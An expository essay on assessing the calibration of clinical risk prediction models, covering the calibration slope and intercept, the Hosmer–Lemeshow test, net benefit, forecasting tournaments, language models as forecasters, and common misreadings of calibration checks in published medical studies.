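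The choice of 0.3 as the width of the slope's confidence interval is a judgement, so Riley and his co-authors suggest simulating calibration curves to see what it means in practice. They drew 100 curves for the covid-19 model at each sample size, assuming that its predictions were right. The curves differed from each other by 5 to 15 percentage points over most of the range with 949 patients, and by 20 to 25 points with 233 patients (100 events). Narrowing the interval to 0.2 would take 2,137 patients and reduce the differences only to 5 to 10 points, which they considered hard to justify.

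### A bad model or a noisy check

With only 100 patients, the curves for the covid-19 model varied widely. Among patients with a predicted risk of 0% to 5%, the height of the curve ranged from 0% to about 30%, and at a predicted risk of 90%, it ranged from about 60% to 100%. Anyone who saw only one of these curves could easily conclude that the model was bad, although every predicted risk was correct.

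Forecaster A, whose true slope is 0.50, can be compared directly with a perfect forecaster who uses the same five values equally often. The standard error formula, using A's event rates instead of A's predictions, gives these approximate ranges for 95% of the estimated slopes.

| Validation cases | Perfect forecaster | Forecaster A |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.59 to 1.41 | 0.20 to 0.80 |
| 300 | 0.77 to 1.23 | 0.33 to 0.67 |
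| 1,000 | 0.87 to 1.13 | 0.41 to 0.59 |

An estimated slope of 0.7 from 100 cases could come from either forecaster. The same estimate from 1,000 cases would fit neither and would suggest a forecaster with moderately extreme predictions.

A reported calibration slope varies by chance with both the patients used to build the model and the patients used to check it. Suppose a model with ten predictors is built on 2,000 patients, with a c-statistic of 0.70 and an event rate of 10%. Its true slope comes from a distribution with a mean of 0.91 and a standard deviation of about 0.10. Checking it on 1,000 new patients gives an estimate with a standard error of about 0.14. The variances add, so the reported slope will usually be between about 0.6 and 1.2, and two teams following the same sound procedure could report slopes of 0.7 and 1.1. About two thirds of the variance comes from the check.

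Adding validation patients makes the estimate of a model's calibration slope more precise, but it doesn't improve a model whose coefficients came from an unlucky development sample. The slope's confidence interval therefore matters more than whether the estimate looks close to 1. An interval of 0.9 to 1.1 is good evidence that the predictions have about the right spread, while an interval of 0.6 to 1.4 is consistent with both a perfect model and a badly overfitted one.

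Significance tests have the same limits. In Ebrahim's simulations, across validation samples of various sizes, the Cox test of whether the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1 detected miscalibration in about 40% of models with a true ICI of 1 percentage point and 98% of those with an ICI of 5 points.

Recalibrating a good model on too few patients can make it worse. Ebrahim recalibrated each model's intercept and slope on a local sample from the same population. For models developed on 500 patients, using 100 local patients made calibration worse. In one scenario with a 10% event rate, TabPFN-3.5's true ICI rose from 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points. With 500 local patients, recalibration helped greatly when the original model was poor. For example, the ICI of FLIC developed on 200 patients with a 3% event rate fell from 1.9 to 0.8 points. But for FLIC, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 models developed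 on 3,000 patients, the same correction raised the ICI by 0.4 to 1.1 points, because 500 patients gave a less precise estimate of the right intercept and slope than the development data had.

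## Calibration checks on real forecasts

On real data, the checks often give conflicting results for the same model. ADNEX, the ovarian cancer model, is a typical case. Its developers fitted it to data from 5,909 women who joined their studies between 1999 and 2012. Van Calster and colleagues checked it on 894 women who joined another study between 2015 and 2019.

The c-statistic of 0.91 and the calibration slope of 0.93 look reassuring, but the O:E ratio of 1.23 and the calibration intercept of 0.81 indicate miscalibration. The average gap between predicted risk and event rate, measured by the integrated calibration index (ICI), was 9.4 percentage points. Someone who read only the c-statistic and the slope would miss an error that affected nearly every woman.

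### A cardiac arrest score in Taiwan

The same pattern appeared in a much smaller study, *Validation of the UB-ROSC Score for Predicting OHCA Survival in Chiayi City* (Chang, Chou and Tsai, 2026), which tested a score for people whose hearts stop outside hospital. UB-ROSC predicts the chance that the heart will start beating again and keep going, so the "risk" here is of a good outcome. Ambulance crews can calculate the score from seven facts, such as the patient's age, the heart rhythm and whether a bystander tried resuscitation. Dividing the score by ten gives the logit of the predicted risk. The score's developers derived it from 1,962 cardiac arrests in northern Italy and southern Switzerland.

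| | ADNEX | UB-ROSC in Chiayi |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 894 | 209 |
| Events | 434 | 68 |
| c-statistic | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Calibration intercept (95% interval) | 0.81 (0.62 to 1.01) | 0.71 (0.36 to 1.05) |
| Calibration slope (95% interval) | 0.93 (0.83 to 1.05) | 0.90 (0.62 to 1.18) |

UB-ROSC ranked patients in Chiayi about as well as in Europe, where its c-statistic was 0.79. But its calibration intercept in Chiayi was 0.71, which means the odds of survival were about twice as high as predicted. A prediction of 10% should have been about 18%, and one of 30% about 47%. The evidence on the calibration slope is weaker. Chang and colleagues take its interval of 0.62 to 1.18 as a sign that the spread of the predictions is right, but that interval also fits a clearly overfitted model.

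The Hosmer–Lemeshow test also rejected the predictions, with a statistic of 28.6. The published p-value, below 0.001, uses 8 degrees of freedom. The correct number is 10, which gives a p-value of about 0.0014, so the predictions still clearly fail the test.

Chang and colleagues also sorted the patients into three risk groups and compared each group's survival with the range the European study had predicted. This check hardly revealed the problem. In the middle group 48.9% survived, which was within the predicted range only because that range was so wide (18% to 72%). The top group had just six patients. Only the bottom group looked wrong, with 15.6% survival against a predicted maximum of 12%.

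More people survived than predicted, which Chang and colleagues suggest was due to fast ambulances, with a median response time of five minutes, and frequent resuscitation by bystanders. Their data cannot show whether they are right. The score already includes both factors, but it gives the same points to any response within ten minutes, so a faster service can raise survival without raising the predictions. The study did not recalibrate the score. Adding a constant to every logit would probably be enough, and with only 68 events it would be safer than also estimating a new slope.

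### What recalibration did for ADNEX

Van Calster and colleagues did recalibrate ADNEX, by re-estimating the intercept and slope on the 894 women.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| c-statistic | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| O:E ratio | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| ICI | 9.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Brier score | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Cancers at or above the 10% threshold (of 434) | 414 | 427 |
| Benign tumours at or above it (of 460) | 164 | 269 |
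| Share of women classified correctly | 79% | 69% |
| Net benefit at the 10% threshold | 0.443 | 0.444 |

They fitted the correction to the same women they checked it on, so the O:E ratio had to be exactly 1. The gains in the ICI and the Brier score are probably slightly overstated for the same reason, though two coefficients cannot overfit 894 cases by much.

The share of women classified correctly fell by ten percentage points, even though the predictions had improved. That share counts a missed cancer and a needless operation as equally bad. Surgeons who offer advanced surgery from a predicted risk of 10% evidently don't think so, because they accept up to nine needless advanced operations for each cancer they treat properly. Net benefit builds this trade-off into the score. With N patients and a treatment threshold t, it is

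net benefit = (true positives)/N − (false positives)/N × t/(1 − t),

where true positives are patients with the event at or above the threshold and false positives are patients without it. At a threshold of 10%, t/(1 − t) is 1/9, so nine false positives cancel out one true positive.

Before recalibration, ADNEX had a net benefit of (414 − 164/9)/894 = 0.443. Giving all 894 women advanced surgery would have scored (434 − 460/9)/894 = 0.428, and giving it to none would have scored 0. ADNEX was therefore worth using even though its predicted risks were too low. It also had a higher net benefit than either policy at every threshold from 5% to 40%, the range that doctors from several countries considered reasonable.

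Recalibration then raised the net benefit by only about 0.001. A corrected risk of 10% corresponds to an original prediction of roughly 4%, so recalibration would change treatment only for women with original predictions between about 4% and 10%. Of these 118 women, 13 (11%) had cancer. At a threshold of 10%, the expected benefits and harms of surgery nearly balance for a group with an 11% risk, so changing their treatment makes little difference. The correction would matter much more for a woman who wanted to know her own risk, since an original prediction of 30% should have been nearly 50%.

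### Why the slope tends to follow the c-statistic

Stevens and Poppe argue for renaming the calibration slope and give two examples from the medical literature. One is PROOF-BP, an equation that predicts how much a patient's blood pressure in the clinic will differ from the pressure measured at home. Because this difference is a number, the slope comes from a straight line fitted to observed against predicted differences. The slope for diastolic pressure was 1.015 in one validation dataset.

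Stevens and Poppe then deliberately made the equation inaccurate by adding 30 mm Hg to every prediction. The altered equation overestimated the difference for every patient in the dataset, by 4 to 60 mm Hg, but the slope was still 1.015.

The other example uses 12 sets of patients with suspected deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a deep vein. An earlier team had built a model on 11 of the sets, checked it on the remaining one, and repeated this until each set had served once as the check. Across the 12 checks, Stevens and Poppe found that the slope had a correlation of 0.95 with the c-statistic and 0.016 with the ratio of expected to observed events. With only 12 points, a true correlation anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.6 could produce a value near 0, but the link with the c-statistic is too strong to be due to chance.

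This seems to contradict the algebra, since doubling every logit halves the slope and leaves the c-statistic alone. A simple model resolves it. Suppose the predicted logits of patients with the event and of patients without it both follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation s. If the calibration slope is b, the two averages lie b·s² apart, and

c-statistic = Φ(b·s/√2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. With s = 1.2, a slope of 1 gives a c-statistic of 0.80 and a slope of 0.5 gives 0.66. The intercept does not appear in the formula at all.

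Doubling a model's logits halves the calibration slope b and doubles the spread s, so the c-statistic does not change. In the thrombosis study, the 12 models were nearly identical because any two of them shared most of their data. If the spread of the predictions was also similar from set to set, only b could vary, and the c-statistic had to rise and fall with it. The correlation between the two therefore comes from testing nearly the same model on different patients, and it would not hold between models in general.

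The formula is useful when a model ranks patients less well in a new hospital. If the c-statistic has dropped but the slope is still near 1, the new patients are probably more alike than the original ones, and the predictions can be used unchanged. If both have dropped, the predictors may be less informative in the new hospital than the model's coefficients imply.

### When the slope breaks down

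A model can also rank patients so well that its calibration slope becomes meaningless. In *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction*, Foo and Chang (2026) fitted a penalized logistic regression to a dataset of 569 breast tumours, 212 of them malignant, with 30 measurements of the cell nuclei in each. They split the data at random 1,000 times, each time fitting the model to 70% of the patients and checking it on the rest.

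The c-statistic averaged 0.995 and the Brier score 0.020, against about 0.234 for a null model, so the model was nearly perfect by these measures. But the calibration slope averaged 1.93, with a standard deviation also of 1.93, even after Foo and Chang had replaced the most extreme 2.5% of values at each end with less extreme ones.

Each check used about 171 patients, and the model misclassified only about four of them at a 50% threshold. A benign tumour with a predicted risk of 0.1% provides almost no information about the slope, because nearly any slope would fit it. The estimate therefore depends on the few patients in the overlap between benign and malignant tumours, and adding or removing one of them can change it drastically. If a test sample has no overlap, the fit keeps improving as the slope grows, and no finite estimate exists.

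An average slope of 1.93 is therefore poor evidence that the predictions were not extreme enough. With only ten of the measurements, the c-statistic was 0.985 and the slope averaged 1.22 with a standard deviation of 0.23. This does suggest that the predictions were slightly too moderate, as one might expect from a penalty. For the full model, the Brier score is much steadier than the slope, with a standard deviation of 0.006.

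Foo and Chang offer a similar but less convincing explanation for another of their datasets. For 2,359 admissions to intensive care, 8.6% of which ended in death, the slopes averaged about 9, with standard deviations between 17 and 27. Foo and Chang attribute this to the rarity of deaths and near-perfect separation, but the c-statistics of 0.70 to 0.77 are far too low for near-perfect separation.

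The Brier scores suggest a more basic fault. They were between 0.18 and 0.21, while forecasting the 8.6% death rate for everyone would have scored 0.079. Other published figures imply that the first version of the model, which used only vital signs, gave patients an average risk of about 44%, roughly five times the death rate. Giving the rare deaths extra weight when fitting the model would produce risks like these. The unstable slopes obscured the problem, but an O:E ratio of about 0.2 would have made it obvious.

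### Weather forecasts

Rain forecasters can check their calibration much more easily than the ambulance service in Chiayi can. They usually state round probabilities such as 10% or 20%, which form natural groups, and they learn the outcome within a day. In 1977 the meteorologist Allan Murphy and the statistician Robert Winkler published a study of American forecasters whose rain probabilities lay close to the diagonal of a reliability diagram.

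An office that issues two rain forecasts a day collects about 2,900 in four years. If these were spread evenly over the 11 round values from 0% to 100%, each value would have about 265 forecasts, enough to estimate how often it rains after a 30% forecast to within 5 or 6 percentage points. Chiayi, with 209 suitable cardiac arrests a year, would need 14 years to collect 2,900 cases.

When forecasters in different places are compared, raw Brier scores favour those in dry places, and the scaled score, which corrects for that, introduces a new distortion. A forecast that is 10 points off adds an average of 0.01 to the Brier score anywhere. That is 4% of the null model's score in a town where it rains on half of all days, but 11% where it rains on one day in ten. Niall MacKay, a mathematician at the University of York, concludes in *Who has the best probabilities?* that there is no fair way to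 compare scores from tournaments with different events.

### Luck in forecasting tournaments

Even when everyone forecasts the same events, their ranking may depend more on luck than on skill. MacKay's department runs prediction tournaments for football's World Cup and European Championship, in which players give probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. MacKay won the first, in 2010, with a Brier score of 0.298 over 64 matches. Giving every result a probability of one third would have scored 0.333. The runner-up, who only submitted probabilities taken from bookmakers' odds, was 0.002 behind MacKay.

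A Brier score lead of 0.002 over 100 questions can easily be due to chance. If every question has a true probability of 50%, a forecaster who always says 60% can expect a score 0.01 worse than one who always says 50%. Over 100 questions, chance typically moves the gap between them by just as much, so the worse forecaster still gets the better score about 16% of the time. Over 400 questions, this falls to about 2%.

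If two players' forecasts typically differ by 10 percentage points, the gap between their average Brier scores has to reach about 0.02 over 100 questions before luck becomes an implausible explanation. By the same rule, a gap of 0.002 would need about 10,000 questions, or more than 150 World Cups of 64 matches. MacKay accepts that the 2010 win was probably lucky and estimates that players in these tournaments could be ranked only to within three to five places.

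Prizes can also distort forecasts. Near the end of the 2010 tournament, MacKay protected the lead by switching to more cautious probabilities, which were almost exactly the bookmakers'. A player in second or third place has an incentive to gamble on extreme forecasts instead. The Brier score encourages honest forecasts when players want the best average score, but not when they only want to finish first, so a calibration plot of tournament forecasts may partly reflect the players' tactics.

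### Language models as forecasters

Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems built for forecasting now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. ForecastBench is a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), superforecasters still led every model, with a Brier score of 0.081 after an adjustment for the difficulty of the questions. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had reported a probable tie. The humans answered their questions in 2024 and the models now answer different ones, so the comparison depends on the adjustment. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in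 the result, raises this objection in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. A contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, which uses a points system instead of Brier scores, avoids the problem because both sides answer the same questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 0.26 in summer 2026 (p = 0.935).

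Although good forecasting systems exist, general-purpose models can be poorly calibrated without special training. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) asked models for probabilities based on scientific evidence, on questions where half the answers were yes. GPT-5.6 and Opus 5 ranked the cases better than chance, but their Brier scores were worse than that of a constant 50% forecast. Their calibration curves lay above the diagonal, so their probabilities were too low. Telling them that half the answers were yes helped somewhat, and training with a proper scoring rule helped much more. No single number was enough to compare the trained models. A classifier had the best Brier score (0.177) and c-statistic (0.820), but models trained by reinforcement learning were better calibrated, with a smoothed calibration error of 0.032 against the classifier's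 0.066.

### When predictions change the outcomes

A medical prediction, unlike a rain forecast, can affect the outcome it predicts, because doctors may treat a patient differently after seeing it. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues worked out what this means for the usual checks.

A hypothetical model predicts the risk of a heart attack for 1,000 patients, none of whom gets a preventive drug. It gives 800 patients a risk of 10% and the other 200 a risk of 40%, and both are exactly right. Doctors then start giving the drug to everyone with a predicted risk above 25%, which halves their risk. The next 1,000 patients are just like the first 1,000.

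| | Before doctors used the model | After |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks among the 800 predicted at 10% | 80 | 80 |
| Heart attacks among the 200 predicted at 40% | 80 | 40 |
| O:E ratio | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Calibration slope | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| c-statistic | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Net benefit at the 25% threshold | 0.040 | −0.013 |

Using the model prevented 40 heart attacks, but every measure got worse. An analyst who saw only the second column would probably diagnose severe overfitting. Recalibrating the model on the new data would lower the 40% predictions to 20%, below the threshold, so doctors would stop giving the drug and the heart attacks would return.

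If the model had stayed calibrated, 40% of the patients predicted at 40% would still have had heart attacks, so the drug would have achieved nothing for them as a group. Van Amsterdam and his co-authors proved a general version of this for a model with one yes-or-no predictor, where doctors had previously treated either everyone or no one. A model that is calibrated before deployment stays calibrated afterwards only if, for each group of patients, the treatment did not change or made no difference to the outcome. They call a model that stays calibrated in this way useless for treatment decisions.

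"Useless" is slightly too strong. If doctors had been giving everyone a drug that does nothing for some patients, a model that led them to stop giving it to those patients would spare them the side effects and stay perfectly calibrated. But with more predictors, a model can stay calibrated while its use harms patients. Among 200 high-risk patients, the drug might lower the risk from 40% to 20% for half and raise it to 60% for the other half. The event rate at a predicted risk of 40% would still be 40%, but 100 patients would be worse off.

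They also show that discrimination can improve while patients do worse. In their example, a cancer centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage disease and wants to treat fewer of them. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws it from the patients it helps most.

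In an invented example, 60% of 500 patients with slow tumours and 40% of 500 with fast tumours used to survive six months, but without radiotherapy survival in the fast group drops to 25%. This means 75 more people die within six months, yet the c-statistic rises from 0.60 to 0.68 because the patients the model ranked as less likely to survive now die more often. In simulations, van Amsterdam and his co-authors found such harmful policies that raised the c-statistic by more than 0.1, without assuming extreme treatment effects. A calibration check would at least detect a change here, since the model predicted 500 survivors and only 425 patients survive. The heart attack model also ended up with fewer events than predicted, but in that case the shortfall was a good outcome.

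Net benefit is the only one of these measures that links predictions to a decision with stated harms. Before doctors used the heart attack model, its net benefit was 0.040, compared with 0 for treating nobody and −0.12 for treating everybody, which correctly favoured using the model. But the calculation is valid only for outcomes that the model has not yet influenced. Once doctors use the model, each patient whose heart attack the drug prevents counts as a false positive, so the net benefit turns negative. Net benefit also gives every true positive the same value, which assumes that treatment equally helps everyone who would otherwise have the event. That assumption fails in the radiotherapy example.

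Van Amsterdam and his co-authors recommend a cluster randomized trial, in which researchers randomly choose which doctors see the predictions and compare how the two groups of patients fare. Comparing outcomes before and after a model is introduced gives weaker evidence, because other treatments and policies may have changed over the same period.

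## How published studies use and misuse the checks

Many studies report how well a model ranks patients (discrimination) but not its calibration. *Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes* reviews 28 studies that tested psychiatric models on new patients. Eleven reported both, 16 reported only discrimination, and one reported neither. According to *Prediction models for prolonged air leak after pulmonary surgery*, only about ten of 26 models had any calibration check.

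Researchers who do check calibration often use the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. *Diagnostic Risk Prediction Models for Upper Gastrointestinal Cancers* found calibration results for 22 of 33 externally validated models, 14 from this test and eight from plots. In *Risk prediction models for venous thromboembolism in stroke*, five of seven studies used the test, and none gave a calibration slope, an intercept or a Brier score. Eight of the 15 studies in *Risk prediction models for central venous catheter-related complications in children* used it, and some accepted a p-value above 0.05 as sufficient evidence of good calibration without drawing a plot.

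Each of these reviews covers one clinical topic, so they can't show how common misuse is across medicine. They do show how a review can repeat conclusions drawn from weak checks. The cancer review reports 20 of its 22 models as well calibrated, mostly based on the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. *In-hospital mortality risk prediction models for patients with acute coronary syndrome* concludes that calibration was good, although five of its studies gave no calibration results. The air leak review is more careful. Every p-value it lists is above 0.2, but it warns that the Hosmer–Lemeshow test can miss serious miscalibration in small samples.

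### The slope without the intercept

Stevens and Poppe searched the Scopus database for medical papers from 2016 and 2017 with "calibration slope" in the title, abstract or keywords. They found 40, set aside seven about methods, and read the other 33, all of which tested a prediction model. Of these, 25 explicitly used the slope as a measure of calibration, one treated it as a measure of discrimination, and seven did not specify what it measured.

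Seventeen of the 33 papers gave the slope as their only measure of calibration. Nine also gave the intercept, and six gave some other measure of whether predictions were right on average. Stevens and Poppe quote a typical interpretation from the slope-only papers, that a slope closer to 1 means better calibration. But a forecaster whose every prediction was too high by one unit on the logit scale would still have a slope of 1, and so would count as perfectly calibrated.

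The remaining paper estimated the slope with the intercept forced to be 0, which mixes two kinds of error. Suppose a model predicts 10% and 20% for two equal groups whose event rates are 18% and 33%. The true odds are twice the predicted odds in both groups, so the slope is 1 and the only fault is that the predictions are too low. With the intercept forced to 0, the estimated slope is about 0.6, which looks like severe overfitting.

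The sample has only 33 papers, so the share that relied on the slope alone could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 67%. The search also found only papers that mentioned the slope prominently, so it missed the many that used only the Hosmer–Lemeshow test.

### Rerunning the Hosmer–Lemeshow test

Yang and Yang (2025), in *A Study on Reproducibility and the Reliability of the Hosmer-Lemeshow Test*, asked whether models that pass the test are any good. They needed the original data to find out, so they went through 88 results of a Google Scholar search for papers that mentioned the test and data availability. Of these, 64 were relevant and had a data statement.

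Few of the data availability statements led to data. In 43 papers, the authors told readers to contact them for the data, but 33 requests got no reply and only two produced usable data. In another 15 papers, the authors said the data were included, but this was true of only five. That left seven papers, with nine models between them.

Eight of the nine models passed the test again, with every number of groups from 5 to 16, although the p-value for a single model sometimes changed by as much as 0.6. The ninth model, which concerned covid-19 vaccination among young Italians, failed with a p-value of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

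Yang and Yang then tried to improve the models by adding predictors from the same data or by recording existing ones in more detail. They could do this for four papers, and found a significantly better model for each.

| Subject | People | Hosmer–Lemeshow p | What improved the model | p for the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 198 | 0.44 | Three more predictors | 0.0007 |
| Leg fractures in men | 76,359 | 0.97 | Four more predictors | 0.0015 |
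| Covid-19 vaccination | 5,313 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Finer age groups and education | 7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Injuries in older patients | 311 | 0.60 or 0.64 | Three levels of injury severity instead of two | 0.00009 |

They conclude that the test has been "improperly certifying a misspecified model". The table is weaker evidence for this than it appears, mainly because a perfectly calibrated model can still be improved. In the opening section's example, a predicted risk of 30% was right for the 100 women and 100 men together but not for either sex alone. Adding sex to the model would improve it with a p-value of about 0.002, much like the fracture model, but a calibration test should not reject the original predictions.

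The vaccination model doesn't support the conclusion either, because it failed the test when Yang and Yang ran it. Extra predictors did not help the injury model, which improved only with a finer severity scale. In the tuberculosis data, the researchers chose the new predictors by searching the same 198 patients they then used to test the improvement. Even if about 30 candidate predictors had all been useless, the best three would have reduced the model's misfit (its deviance) by roughly 12 points. The actual reduction was 17, so the p-value of 0.0007 is far too small.

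The search also excluded papers that mentioned calibration close to the name of the test, which probably removed many that had checked calibration in other ways. The study is good evidence about data sharing, and it shows that a model can pass the test and still leave out useful information. Forecaster B, who passes the test with 100 cases, is a better example of the test missing real miscalibration.

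One of the seven papers used the test to choose predictors, keeping those whose one-predictor model passed. Yang and Yang replaced the outcomes in that paper's data with random ones, and in about 98% of runs every predictor still passed, nearly always with a p-value close to 1. This happens because a logistic regression with a single yes-or-no predictor exactly reproduces the event rate in both groups of the data it was fitted to, so the gaps between observed and expected events are 0 however useless the predictor is.

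### Reading a pass as proof

*The prognostic value of DIC score combined with lactate* (2026), a study of patients with cirrhosis and internal bleeding, states that a p-value above 0.05 means accepting the hypothesis that calibration is good. This is a basic misreading, because with few patients even badly calibrated predictions can produce a p-value above 0.05.

Shang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of a predictive model for chronic pain*, predicted lasting pain after keyhole lung surgery. They built the model on 595 patients and checked it on 149 others, 55 of whom had lasting pain. In those 149 patients, the calibration slope was 0.76 (95% interval 0.51 to 1.02) and the Hosmer–Lemeshow p-value was 0.765. They reported "excellent calibration accuracy".

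If the average prediction is about right, a slope of 0.76 means that a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to an actual risk of roughly 84%. At the bottom of the interval, the actual risk would be about 75%, as it is for forecaster A. The interval only just includes 1, and a test of whether the slope is 1 would give a p-value of about 0.07. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test gave a p-value of 0.765 on the same patients because it spreads them over ten groups of about 15 and ignores the direction of the errors.

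The model may well be better than 0.76 suggests. Pain in the first days after surgery was a very strong predictor, and 595 patients is a reasonable number for five coefficients, so chance in the small check could explain much of the shortfall. But the check was too small to distinguish a good model from a badly overfitted one, so it doesn't justify the word "excellent".

Shang and colleagues also cite a slope of 1.00 and an intercept of 0.00 on the development data, values that the fitting method guarantees. They read a Brier score of 0.16 as a sign of acceptable calibration. Predicting the 37% event rate for everyone would have scored 0.23, so the model clearly beat that baseline, but the Brier score doesn't separate calibration from resolution.

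*Development and Validation of a Nomogram Based on Red Blood Cell* (2026), on telling an inherited blood condition from iron deficiency, reports an intercept of 4.17 × 10⁻¹³ on its development data, which is 0 plus the computer's rounding error. It describes calibration as good in both development and validation, with Hosmer–Lemeshow p-values of 0.057 and 0.054. The paper used 8 degrees of freedom for the validation p-value. With the correct 10, it would be 0.12, which passes more comfortably but is still weak evidence of good calibration.

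Researchers sometimes consider a model adequately calibrated even after it fails a calibration test. *Development and internal validation of a prediction model for early identification* (2026) presents a model that predicts kidney injury in patients with sepsis. The model passed the test on the development data (p = 0.11) but failed it in validation (p = 0.002). The researchers blamed the test's sensitivity to sample size and to the number of groups, and accepted the model because its calibration curve looked acceptable. Their objection is sound for huge datasets, but these cohorts were of moderate size. An overfitted model would also pass on the patients used to develop it and fail on new ones. A calibration slope and intercept with confidence intervals would have shown how large the error was.

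### Corrected results that nobody uses

Some studies properly estimate performance on new patients and then disregard the result. *Development and validation of a predictive model for severe radiation-induced esophagitis* (Zhang, Quan and colleagues, 2025) reports on 105 patients with lung cancer, 17 of whom developed severe inflammation of the gullet during radiotherapy. The researchers chose five predictors from 32 candidates and correctly repeated the selection in every bootstrap sample. After correction, the c-statistic fell from 0.771 to 0.608 and the Brier score rose from 0.114 to 0.176, which is worse than the 0.136 from forecasting the 16% event rate for everyone.

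The interval for the corrected Brier score ran from 0.114 to 0.247, so the model may not be worse than the null model, but there is no good evidence that it is better. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the corrected slope and intercept were unstable, yet they conclude that calibration was generally acceptable, citing a Hosmer–Lemeshow p-value of 0.449 for the model fitted to the full sample.

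In *Clinical and Echocardiographic Determinants of Moderate Heart Failure in Children*, Utamayasa, Nastiti and colleagues (2026) fitted a risk model to data from 219 children with heart defects. Its calibration slope was 1.005 on the same data, 0.896 after a bootstrap correction, and 0.846 in leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each child's risk from a model fitted to the other 218. They describe this as acceptable calibration with "minimal optimism".

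"Acceptable" is defensible, since correcting for a slope of 0.846 lowers a prediction of 90% to about 87%. "Minimal optimism" is harder to defend, because the slope means the logits are spread about 18% too widely. Utamayasa and colleagues also chose the five predictors partly by how strongly each was related to the outcome in the same children. If the resampling did not repeat that choice, even 0.846 is too favourable.

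In a study of moderate heart failure in children, the researchers justified their sample size by citing 26 events per predictor. They used the 131 children with moderate heart failure, but the usual rule counts the smaller group, here the 88 without it, which gives about 18. The larger worry is that they excluded 7,828 of 8,047 records as incomplete, so good calibration in the remaining 219 would be little evidence of good calibration in the rest.

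*A radiomics–deep learning nomogram integrating intratumoral and peritumoral DCE-MRI features* (2026) interprets similar results more carefully. Its combined model, which predicts how breast cancers respond to treatment, passed the Hosmer–Lemeshow test on held-out patients (p = 0.115), but had a calibration slope of 0.818 and an intercept of 0.328. The paper reports that the predictions were somewhat too extreme and too low, and that the model needs recalibration.

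### What the guidance asks for

Van Calster and colleagues wrote their overview for STRATOS, an international initiative that produces guidance on statistical methods. The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists four essentials: the c-statistic, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the event.

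Van Calster and colleagues rate the O:E ratio, the calibration intercept, the slope, the ICI, the expected calibration error and the Brier score as optional. They consider the O:E ratio, intercept and slope only partial assessments, and note that the ICI and the expected calibration error don't show whether predictions are too high or too low. They prefer a smoothed curve to grouped points. They call the Hosmer–Lemeshow test outdated and don't include it among the 32 measures they rate.

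Van Calster and colleagues have looser requirements for internal validation, where the test patients come from the same population as the development patients. The average prediction is then usually right and the main danger is overfitting, so they prefer a plot but accept a calibration slope alone. Stevens and Poppe want researchers to show that predictions are right on average even in internal validation. This check hardly matters for an ordinary logistic regression, but it matters a great deal if the developers gave rare events extra weight, as probably happened with the intensive care model in the previous section. Stevens and Poppe have the stronger argument, because the O:E ratio is so easy to add.

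*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging studies of prediction models. It has 16 questions about how researchers built a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. The evaluation questions include whether the researchers used data beyond the development data, whether the sample was large enough, whether any resampling repeated every step of model building, and whether they measured performance appropriately, for example by calibration, discrimination and net benefit. Another question is whether developers who used extra weighting or other corrections for rare events recalibrated the model afterwards.

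The tool distinguishes bias, which makes an estimate systematically wrong, from imprecision, which makes its interval wide. A study can therefore have a low risk of bias and still leave a model's calibration largely unknown.

A model can meet a basic requirement for calibration with little evidence. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models* (2026) applied the PROBAST criteria to seven models for patients with an infection caused by dialysis. Three met the basic requirement for calibration, two with only a plot and the third with only a Hosmer–Lemeshow test. None had a slope or an intercept.

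The overall ratings can also be too uniform to be useful. *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data* (2026) rated 40 of 48 fertility studies at high risk of bias, 37 of them partly because of their analysis, and only one at low risk. A reader choosing between the 40 needs the answers to the individual questions. The review also found that no study had checked calibration within subgroups. It describes this check as a better test of whether a model serves each group than subgroup c-statistics, which depend partly on how much risk varies within the group.

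TRIPOD+AI is a 2024 checklist of what papers on prediction models should report. Utamayasa and colleagues followed it, and Shang and colleagues followed TRIPOD. Both papers report the slopes that undercut their own descriptions, so readers can judge for themselves, but following a checklist does not ensure that researchers interpret the numbers correctly.

Guidance differs on how much weight to give the Brier score. The PROBAST+AI glossary, which draws on TRIPOD+AI, gives it as an example of a measure of overall accuracy and gives separate examples for discrimination and calibration. Van Calster and colleagues prefer to assess discrimination and calibration separately, and find the score most useful for comparing models on the same patients. The stroke and cancer reviews treat the score as a measure of calibration, but neither of these sources does.

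Van Calster and colleagues also ask researchers to publish protocols in advance and to share code and data where they can, to discourage them from searching for flattering results. They posted the predicted risk and outcome of each of the 894 women in the ADNEX study. Those two values per woman are enough to compute the slope, the Brier score and the calibration plot, and sharing them discloses far less about patients than sharing a full dataset would.
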